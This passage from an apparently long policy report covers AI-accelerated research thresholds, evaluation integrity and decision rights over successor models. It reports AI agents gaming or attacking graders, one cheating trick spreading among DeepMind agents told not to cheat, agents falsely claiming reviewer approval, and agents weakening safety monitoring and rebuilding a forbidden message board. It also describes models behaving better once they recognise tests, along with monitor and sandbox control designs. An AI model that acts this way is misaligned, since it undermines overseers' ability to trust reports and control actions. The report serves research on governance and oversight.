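| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past identified an acceleration only afterwards |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
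| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The system card and the second amendment are compatible, despite appearances, because they cover different things. The card is about one model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff, while the amendment is about the company's pace. The policy counts a doubling of that pace that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company could meet the threshold before any existing model met it.

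METR's findings came out between the two amendments and may have influenced the determination. But three days before they appeared, Anthropic had already written that it might imminently meet the threshold, so the findings can't be the whole explanation. Outsiders can't judge the determination on its merits because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

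The determination had few visible effects. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Some of the work was already under way or finished. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it met its goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Progress on security was more doubtful, and by July Anthropic had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years.

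A larger change came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy does not make a general pause in releases an automatic result of meeting the threshold, so the threshold does not by itself explain the pause. The company had also been working on the pace of development for some time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October plan for a policy framework on how fast development should go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A pause in public releases would not in itself slow the development loop, because the company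 can keep using its models internally.

On 2 December, Anthropic updated its policy page, which still lists the July version as the current policy.

### Choosing the reference period

A threshold set at a doubling of the rate of progress has to specify the baseline rate. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index until 2023, 16 points a year in 2024 and 2025 after a new training method arrived, and 28 points a year now. Progress is 2.8 times as fast as in the first period but only 1.75 times as fast as in the second, so whether the company has crossed the threshold depends on which period is the baseline.

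Anthropic's policy requires the rate of progress to double relative to two baselines. The first is the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the second is the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three model generations. Using both makes it harder to mistake an ordinary good year for AI-driven acceleration. It also sets a high bar, and the expected rate has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. That estimate depends more on opinion as the company gets further from the time when people did nearly all the research.

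A fixed baseline period with published scores is better than a baseline that moves forward every year. If a company speeds up by 40% each year, its pace never doubles from one year to the next, but after three years it is 2.7 times the original. Benchmarks go out of date, but when a company has to change them, it can score a few older models on the new ones to connect the two series.

### Allowing for delay and error

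Even with a well-chosen reference period, the measured pace can lag behind the real one. Suppose progress doubles in speed overnight on 1 January and the company measures its pace as an average over the past twelve months. The average is 1.25 times the old rate at the end of March and 1.5 times at the end of June. It reaches 2 only at the end of December, when the company has already made two years of progress at the old rate. With a threshold of 1.5, the company would have had warning at the end of June. A shorter averaging period would react sooner but could mistake a single large jump for a lasting change.

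Companies can gain time by tracking evidence that is available before benchmark scores, such as the early training results of unreleased models. They can also forecast, as Anthropic did in November. A forecast is available early enough to be useful, but it is much easier to skew than a measurement, in either direction. A company that acts on forecasts should therefore record them with dates and probabilities, so that an evaluator can later check how accurate they were.

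Measurement error calls for a similar margin. If the error around the figure of 1.97 followed a bell curve with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true acceleration exceeds 2 would be about 46%. For a figure of 2.03, it would be about 54%. The two cases are nearly identical, yet a company that compares only its central estimate with the threshold would report a crossing in the second case but not the first. It would be more sensible to act once the chance of having crossed reaches some agreed level, perhaps one in four.

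How low to set the threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. If it triggers only better logging and an outside review, a false alarm does little damage, so the threshold can be low. Halting development is far more disruptive and justifies waiting for stronger evidence. This is a good reason to have more than one threshold, with light safeguards when research reaches, say, 1.5 times its old pace and stricter ones when it reaches twice that pace.

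Anthropic has handled this kind of doubt well in the past. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed the entry-level research threshold, so it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It took on some of the extra work that crossing the threshold would require, without settling whether a model had crossed it.

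### Who judges, and what follows

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether each risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. A risk report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

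These two officers know the evidence and can act quickly, but they also answer for the company's commercial success or work closely with those who do. An outside judge might have reached the same verdict in August, since most of the METR researchers involved also leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. But METR would have changed the public wording. If an outside evaluator had had the right to publish its own estimate beside the company's, readers would have known in August that the judgement was close, even if the company kept the final decision.

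Where a company has to report its judgment may also matter. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, whereas a company can be sued for a false statement in a share prospectus. This risk may have encouraged Anthropic to report its determination promptly in the filing. But it does not ensure that a company explains its judgment well, because securities law protects investors, who may care more about how a threshold affects revenue than about whether the safeguards work.

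The requirements a threshold triggers have to match the kind of threshold it is, and Anthropic's match poorly. Its plans for the threshold include outside review of risk reports. But the policy's firm minimum requires such a review only when a report both leaves out important evidence and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Read literally, a determination about the company's pace and its future models does not bring any current model under that rule. A requirement meant for a pace threshold should apply to the whole development effort from the date of the determination.

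Another of Anthropic's commitments does cover future models. If the company has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will build one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise is serious, but it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because several companies have similarly capable models, it may seldom apply.

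The threshold could also require the company to publish, within thirty days of its determination, the estimate it relied on and the state of each safeguard. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next one after August's is due by mid-February 2027, about three months after the determination. It already works to a thirty-day limit when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed.

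### The case for flexible thresholds and the case against

Anthropic argues that nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its own experience supports this, because two rules in the first version of its policy would have been mistakes if a regulator had written them into law. One required evaluations every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late because its teams were improving the tests, and it later lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The other called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence.

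Competition is another reason for flexibility. If a company must stop at a fixed point whatever its rivals do, the least careful rival may take the lead. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its February rewrite. The November determination also supports leaving some room for judgment, because under a rule that counted only observed doublings, Anthropic could have waited for more benchmark scores while its research sped up.

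Anthropic has used its freedom to revise its policy when it had most to gain from a lenient reading. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, the first just after admitting that it was hard to rule out having crossed an existing threshold. It gave competition as the reason, and the new policy added regular risk reports and more outside review, so it would be unfair to treat the rewrite as simply a way to escape the threshold. But outsiders, and employees wondering whether to complain, can't easily tell whether such a change corrects the policy or weakens it.

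In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the threshold definitions in the August risk report had become more specific. More detail makes a threshold easier to apply, but it also adds conditions that a company can say it hasn't met. Anthropic's pace threshold now requires a doubling against both reference rates, a plausible link to automation, and a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a company that wanted to avoid finding that it had crossed the threshold would need to doubt only one of these conditions.

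The rules for changing a threshold can limit the damage. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes the new text and a record of the differences by the day it takes effect, so readers can see what changed but have no chance to object beforehand. The two people who propose changes also judge whether the company has crossed a threshold.

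A company could remain free to correct bad tests without being free to move a threshold just as it comes within reach. It could announce changes some weeks ahead, require the trust's approval for any that loosen a threshold, and report its next assessment under both the old and the new wording. If the two results differed, the stricter one would apply until an outside evaluator had examined the reason for the change. This would delay some harmless corrections, and a few weeks matter at the current pace of research. The notice period could therefore apply only to changes that loosen a threshold, so that the company could tighten one immediately.

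## Keeping tests independent of the models they judge

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the test behind it. AI systems now help with this testing by writing questions, building the simulated environments in which agents work, grading the results and summarising them for decision-makers. This saves a lot of labour. But if a model that helps to develop its successor wrongly treats a statistical shortcut as sound, it may write training examples that use the shortcut and later give the successor full marks for the same mistake.

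### Writing questions and building environments

For the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet METR's standard without being one that METR would use. For now, AI helps more with building tests that people have thought of than with thinking of new ones, though at this rate of improvement that may change soon.

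A plausible test with a gap is more dangerous than a useless one, because the gap is harder to see. Suppose research code can go wrong in ten equally common ways, and a model overlooks two of them both when it writes code and when it writes tests, so its tests cover only the other eight. A successor with the same two blind spots could score 100% on those tests and still make both kinds of mistake. Adding a thousand more questions from the same model would not reveal this.

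Environments can contain shortcuts that their makers never noticed. *RoboPhD* (2026) compares three systems that improve AI agents by trial and error. One task simulates the use of spare cloud computers that are only sometimes available. During development, one system found that an agent could read future availability from the simulator's internal state, which gave it a far better score than any agent could get without that information. The other two systems missed the flaw in more than 20 preliminary runs. Even if the runs were independent, 20 runs without finding a flaw would rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that turn up in more than about one run in seven.

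An agent may be able to attack its own grader. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), agents told to attack the graders of two coding benchmarks passed tasks without solving them. An agent may also target a grader without being told to. *AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their grader worked, because they had found a shortcut and wrongly expected the grader to check for it.

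When one agent finds a flaw in a grader, it can quickly spoil a whole set of results. Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 formal conjectures, with orders not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread through the agents' shared library in 27 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Agents that share a library therefore can't be counted as independent trials. This happened in formal mathematics, where automatic checking should be at its most reliable.

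### Graders that favour familiar work

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges ranked that same answer. Comparing rankings of the same answer helps separate bias from quality, since a judge that often picks its own work may simply have done the best work. Alibaba's Qwen showed this bias even though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias.

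Judges in that experiment also favoured answers from their own model family, by about the same amount. But the calculation included judgments by the model that wrote each answer, so it does not show that models favour answers from other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites stronger evidence, including work by Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that judges favoured their own family even when grading against a fixed rubric.

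Other results point the opposite way. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of constraints for a story. Models had chosen each set from a shared list, so the sets carried no trace of anyone's writing style. When the judges did not know who had chosen a set, their preference for their own work disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another's, whoever had chosen them.

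These findings are compatible if most of the bias comes from style. Removing the name from a medical answer still leaves its author's phrasing, which a selection from a list doesn't have. If so, a company that has to grade a successor with a related model would do better to remove the names and have the grader score measured results rather than a well-written report about them.

Some apparent favouritism is just error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that got a hard question wrong may also misjudge other wrong answers to it. The paper therefore measures how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, subtracts how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. The distinction affects the remedy, because using another developer's grader can reduce favouritism but won't help with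 questions that are too hard for every grader.

### A check on a grader

In Anthropic's next-step test, Claude judged whether Claude or a human researcher had suggested the better next step, which creates an obvious risk of favouritism. Claude's suggestions won 64% of the time on 129 moments when the human had gone astray. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well. Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time on those, so the judge evidently doesn't pick Claude regardless of the evidence.

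A smaller bias could still be present. In the worst case, none of Claude's suggestions on the 127 good moments was really better, and the judge was wrong about all of the 20% it preferred. If it made the same error equally often on the other moments, and never missed a suggestion that was better, the true figure there would be

(0.64 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 55%

The same correction lowers the 51% for the best model of November 2025 to 39%. The improvement between the two models remains, because a constant bias towards Claude affects both. The comparison with people is less certain. With only 129 moments, chance could also move the 64% by about eight points in either direction.

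The judge also had information about where the human's step had led, but not Claude's, because nobody had tried it. On the first set of moments, it was therefore comparing Claude's untested suggestion with a known detour, which favored the suggestion, and on the second set with a known success. The most convincing check would be to carry out a random sample of Claude's suggestions, but that would mean repeating parts of the research. It would take less work to have researchers who took no part in the sessions judge a sample, and then publish how often they agreed with Claude.

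### How grader errors inflate a score

A grader makes two kinds of error, failing good work and passing bad work, and they rarely cancel out:

score = (true success rate × share of good work passed) + (true failure rate × share of bad work passed)

Suppose a model truly succeeds at 53% of its tasks, and the grader passes 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. The reported score is 60%. If the company then trains the model on this grader's verdicts, the model can raise its score by doing better work or by making bad work look good. The table shows what happens if it learns only to make bad work look good, so that 40% of its bad work passes.

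| | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Reported score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% of 53 = 50.4 | 20% of 47 = 9.4 | 60% | 53% |
| After training | 95% of 53 = 50.4 | 40% of 47 = 18.8 | 69% | 53% |

A company that knows its grader's error rates can reverse the formula, but only if those rates are up to date. The old rates correctly turn 60% back into 53%, but they turn the later 69% into 66%, an apparent gain of 13 points when the model has not improved. People therefore need to regrade a sample of each new model's work. In this example, 16% of the work that passes is bad before training and 27% afterwards, so regrading a few hundred passes from each model would reveal the change.

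Real graders can be much worse than this one. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report and runs the software project's own tests on its fix. METR found in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. Maintainers may reject working code for reasons such as poor style, so not all of these are false passes. But a company that used the raw score to decide whether a model could replace engineers would considerably overestimate the model.

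The Chinese developer MiniMax seems to have run into the training problem in practice. *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), a podcast, describes how the company trained a model to write mathematical proofs that an AI checker scored. Scores rose, but the model had learned, in part, how to satisfy the checker with flawed proofs. A single multiplication was enough to refute one proof that had a perfect score. Staff discovered the problem only when they read the proofs, after hundreds of rounds of training. MiniMax's new checker has four layers, each of which blocks a trick the earlier model used. That should stop the old tricks, but somebody will have to keep reading the proofs to find new ones.

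### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently. This is a particular problem for honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which took a couple of days, in which one line was added to a honeypot saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%. It hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

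Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as the next-best model across a wider set of honeypots, but it cheated on a flawed coding task that was not a honeypot. The results are tentative, as peralice says, but they suggest that some of the apparent gain in honesty came from the model recognising the tests.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge then scored them. Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the card doesn't report how the choices changed or by how much. Without that information,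 readers can't tell whether the card's other results make the model look safer than it is.

Models can also tell different kinds of test apart. Three researchers writing for METR in November compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish them, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Such a model could behave carefully in the alignment tests and show its full ability only in the capability tests.

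Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour seems to depend on the model and the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the experiments. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that a model takes fewer covert actions when its written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found little effect in the open-weight models they tried. A company therefore has to measure the effect in each new model and can't assume a correction for it.

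Developers also can't rely on counting how often a model writes that it is in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely wrote this down, and says they probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in them, even if it never mentions a test. Developers should therefore keep descriptions of their tests out of training data. That is harder when the model that writes the data has also worked on the tests.

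More realistic tests help keep models from recognising that they are being tested. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) built the honeypots in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* from coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. Gemini models seldom recognised these as tests, and when they did, it was usually because of a prompt that encouraged them to act independently, not because of the environment. The models did not scheme unprompted. However, such tests need real internal code, which a company may not want to show to outsiders.

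If a model is still likely to recognise a test, the company can at least limit what it claims from the results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that looks for signs that a model recognised a test, starting with differences in behaviour that outsiders can check. The audit then produces a limited claim instead of a score. For example, a risk report might state that a model did not sabotage code in settings it appeared to recognise as tests, and make no claim about other settings.

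### Summaries for the people who decide

Executives and regulators seldom read test transcripts; they read summaries, which are also increasingly written by AI. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If a release decision draws on 30 AI-written summaries, each with an independent 2% chance of such a fault, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 45%.

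The errors can be hard to spot. A grader correctly marked attempts by Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. When peralice first skimmed the attempts, the grader seemed wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest. Anyone who read only those explanations would have overruled the grader.

Another AI can check summaries against the underlying logs, but somebody then has to check its findings. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* covers a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs. The study produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three in five warnings would waste a reviewer's time. A simpler method is to link every claim in a summary to the logs behind it and have a person follow a few of those links,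 chosen at random, before the decision. Index figures, such as Claude's rating of its own automation level, can be linked and checked in the same way.

### Abilities that outgrow the tests

A test is of little use if its tasks are too easy, even when the grader is honest and the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has been doubling about every four months. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

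By September, METR (2026) was basing its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. A test can lose its independence less obviously when an outside tester runs short of hard tasks and has to depend more on the company it is assessing.

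METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Few people have time to attempt these, so METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is good evidence that models are improving fast, but a threshold set at a particular horizon would need a very wide margin.

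Longer tasks also leave out much of the judgment that research needs, because a program can't check whether a research direction was worth choosing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures two companies published for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Converting benchmark scores into horizons may account for some of this gap, but the gap is large enough that a regulator should also ask for results on real work.

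That evidence will take time to build up. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models also did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, so having AI grade such work would not solve the problem yet.

### Remedies and their costs

An outside organisation can write tests and withhold them from developers, so that nobody can train a model on the questions or change them after a bad result. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so it can easily check for leaks by comparing a model's results with and without the public tasks. When METR (2026) did this in March, most models performed about the same with or without them, but the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40% when they were removed. METR thought the high scores that caused this gap were legitimate, so a gap justifies an investigation but does not prove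 a leak.

Outside researchers can't check private test questions for mistakes, and the questions gradually stop being private because they pass through the developer's computers each time a tester runs them through the developer's interface. The tester therefore needs an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions or train on them, and a supply of fresh questions in case the developer breaks it.

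A grader can compare a model's answers with ones that people worked out independently, which matters most when the grader could not solve the problem itself. Human answers are expensive, though. If three people at $100 an hour each attempt 100 tasks of 16 hours, the total is $480,000. If the tasks have to double in length every four months to keep up with the models, the same test costs eight times as much a year later. A company could save money by buying human answers only for the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

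Graders from other developers reduce the risk of favouritism, and using several also reduces ordinary error. If three graders each pass 20% of bad work and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote passes only about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still passes 20% and costs three times as much. Nobody can tell which case applies without human grades. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, used a panel of three judge models and compared its verdicts with human ones. It found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own family, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was unstable when it judged alone and agreed least with the human verdicts.

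Developers may not want to send an unreleased model's work to a competitor's model for grading. They can instead use an open-weight model on their own computers, though it will probably be weaker than the model it is grading. A weaker model can still grade well if it has a human-written answer to compare against, which is another reason to pay people to write some.

Companies should also ban a model from editing the tests used to judge it. Restricting its access works better than instructing it, since instructions were not enough for the agents in Google DeepMind's conference. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes how to keep the grader out of the tested agent's reach. AI agents used 4.8 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) to convert existing benchmarks to this arrangement, although 92% of those tokens were stored context that they reread.

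The ban slows the correction of bad tests, which are common. Anthropic notes that models often level off below 100% on a benchmark because some of its questions are ambiguous or impossible to solve. The tested model may be the first to find such errors, so it should be able to report them, but a person or another developer's model should decide whether to correct them. Every earlier model then needs a new score on the corrected test, or higher scores caused by the correction will look like progress.

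In the development loop, the ban has to cover the current model as well as the successor being tested. If the current model wrote the successor's training data, it may share the successor's blind spots, and it could leak the tests into that data. But excluding it from all work on tests would mean doing that work without the company's best programmer. A reasonable compromise is to let it write the code that runs an environment, while people inside or outside the company choose what to test and keep the answers and the grader where the model can't see them.

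## Deciding who approves changes to the next model

After a sound test of a model, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. This decision comes up many times before the next model is finished, for example when an agent proposes a new data filter or when staff want to use a half-trained model in their own research. If a company has not settled who decides, whoever is doing the work will decide, and that is increasingly an agent.

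*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time. The paper uses "control" to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to make a difference, and that they are held accountable if they fail to. A company can put this into practice through decision rights, written rules on who may propose, approve, halt and resume each kind of change.

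### Proposing, approving, halting and resuming

Anyone, including an AI agent, can safely propose a change, because a proposal alters nothing by itself. A named person who did not write the change should decide whether to approve it. Stopping the work should be easy, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, while a late one can leave a fault in the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

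Resuming work should be harder than halting it, and the people whose work was delayed should not make the decision alone. According to a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, OpenAI wiped a message board in mid-2026 that its agents had built to communicate between runs that should have stayed separate. The agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Whoever approves a restart therefore needs to check whether the company has fixed the cause of the problem or only removed its latest symptom.

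An approval also needs limits. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner and a one-line purpose, limiting its permissions to what that purpose requires, and having it stop on a set date unless someone extends its approval. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running. They call the figure rough, and the survey was done for a vendor of control tools, which stood to benefit from a high number.

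The table shows one way to divide the rights. A company could divide them differently, but no row should give all four rights to the same person or system.

| Change to | May propose | Approves | May halt | May resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code or rewards | Any researcher or agent | A named engineer outside the project | Any employee or monitor | The approver, once someone has explained the fault in writing |
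| Training data | Any researcher or agent | A named person who has seen an independent check | Any employee or monitor | The approver, after a fresh check of the data |
| Tests | Anyone, though the tested model may only report errors | Someone outside the team training the model | Any employee or outside tester | The approver, after rescoring earlier models |
| The successor itself | Research leaders | A senior executive, after hearing a written challenge | Any employee, monitor or outside panel | The outside panel |

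The company should record each significant approval before anyone acts on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. The company would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary that names the person who decided but not the people who objected, so that junior staff can object without being penalized.

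If something goes wrong, a review would judge the decision on what the approver knew at the time, so approvers would not be blamed for reasonable decisions that turned out badly. An approver who expected blame for every bad outcome would have a reason to refuse useful work, including safety research that sounds alarming when described, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

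### Four points where a person can be required

It is easiest to reject a high-stakes experiment before it starts, when there is nothing to undo. An experiment is high-stakes if its output could shape the successor model or if its agents could reach systems outside the company. The approver needs to know what permissions the agents will have and what result would end the experiment early. Small trials that stay isolated can go ahead without approval, because reviewing them would take more effort than running them.

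Before the company commits thousands of chips for weeks to the main training run, the approver should see the final data sources and filters, the changes that AI made to the training program, and any unexplained faults in the current model. The company can still stop the run later, but each week of training makes stopping more expensive and gives managers another reason to continue.

This is also the natural place to stop unfinished checks from piling up, a problem that Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and its one review team needs four months for each. The review of the first model ends four months after that model is ready. The review of the sixth ends nine months after that model is ready, just as the company finishes its ninth, so the findings are about a model three generations old.

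Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish both times, along with a rule, fixed in advance, on which checks must be complete before the next major step. They don't treat the comparison as a measure of safety, since a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. Under a strict version of the rule, the company in the example could finish models no faster than it could review them, so it would have to hire reviewers or slow down. A company that adopted such a rule alone would fall behind its rivals, so Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish the rule at first, and leave binding consequences to a later contract.

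Whoever approves a new model for internal deployment decides whether it may help build the next one. Approving only the finished model is too late if staff already use early versions to improve later ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. The approval rule should therefore cover any version that staff use for work that shapes a later one, even an unnamed version that only ten people can use.

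Proposals for overseeing AI can fail to cover changes to the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor block training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases of models above a set capability, and agents that operate outside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). A new model could spend months inside a sandbox writing its successor's training data before the supervisor could block anything.

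Release is the most visible decision and the last of perhaps hundreds. By then, people or agents have chosen which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor, and whoever approves the release inherits those choices. A company can later withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall published weights. Anthropic's November pause in general releases, which Eadicicco reported, applies only to the release decision.

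### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposal

Ginns and colleagues combined most of these rights in one plan, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in December 2026. They observe that oversight in nuclear power, aviation and finance assumes people can understand the work, keep up with its pace and hold someone to account. Self-improving AI would undermine all three assumptions.

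In one plan, the AI that does the research works in a sandbox and can act on the outside world only through a gateway, which is ordinary software rather than another AI model. The gateway permits only operations that people have approved in advance, and it can stop any action at once. Before each project, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work proceeds at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training process or to the evaluations that will judge it, needs a written case and a human signature. Creating a successor model or putting it into use always needs a signature.

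One monitoring model from the same developer checks every action. A second, from a different developer, must approve any action that isn't routine. An outside review panel oversees the second monitor. Either monitor can freeze a run on its own. Only a human member of the outside panel can lift the freeze, so nobody inside the company can restart the work.

Requiring a person to sign off on every successor is the simplest part of the plan and probably the most useful. However fast research runs between generations, each new generation still needs a person's approval. This only works if there are clear generations. A company that updated one model a little each night might never create anything it called a successor, so the rule would also need to limit how much further training a model can have before someone has to sign off again.

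The tiers are more vulnerable, because the researchers who sort the actions usually want the project to go ahead. If they mark a change to a data filter as routine, it needs no written case. The second monitor's checks on samples of routine work offer some protection, but a panel could do more by defining the tiers itself, so that researchers only apply them. The gateway also blocks anything that nobody approved beforehand, so a project that takes an unexpected turn has to wait. This is safe but will annoy good researchers, who may respond by asking for very broad approvals.

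A company would also have to decide who prepares the written case. If the research model prepares it, the human approver depends on an account from the model requesting the change. The gateway keeps a separate record of every action, with a copy outside the company, so the approver could at least check parts of the case against that record.

The rule on freezes could overwhelm the panel. Anthropic's live monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent actions in August. If one in a hundred had been serious enough to freeze a run, the panel would have had to consider about seven freezes a day from that company alone. It would need technical staff on call and a time limit for each decision. Otherwise the company would have a strong motive to make its monitors less sensitive. The plan also requires a developer to let a competitor's model inspect its most secret work, and Ginns and colleagues acknowledge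 that this assumes developers are willing or legally required to do so.

The plan's designers tested it against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on something AI systems had already done in experiments. The plan stopped three of the incidents before they took effect but not the other two, even though its designers had chosen the cases. The exercise took place on paper, so it can reveal gaps in the rules but can't show whether the monitors would notice a real fault or the panel would respond when called. Five chosen cases also can't give a success rate.

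The two failures matter for the design because, if approval sometimes fails even in theory, a company has to prepare for faults that get past it. It should keep the previous model ready for use, save checkpoints before each major change, and record which data and grades each model produced so that it can remove that data and those grades later.

### How many changes people can review

Any plan that relies on human approval has to fit within the hours that people have. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers, each of whom can review carefully for 6 hours a day and needs 20 minutes for each change:

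20 reviewers × 6 hours × 3 changes an hour = 360 changes a day

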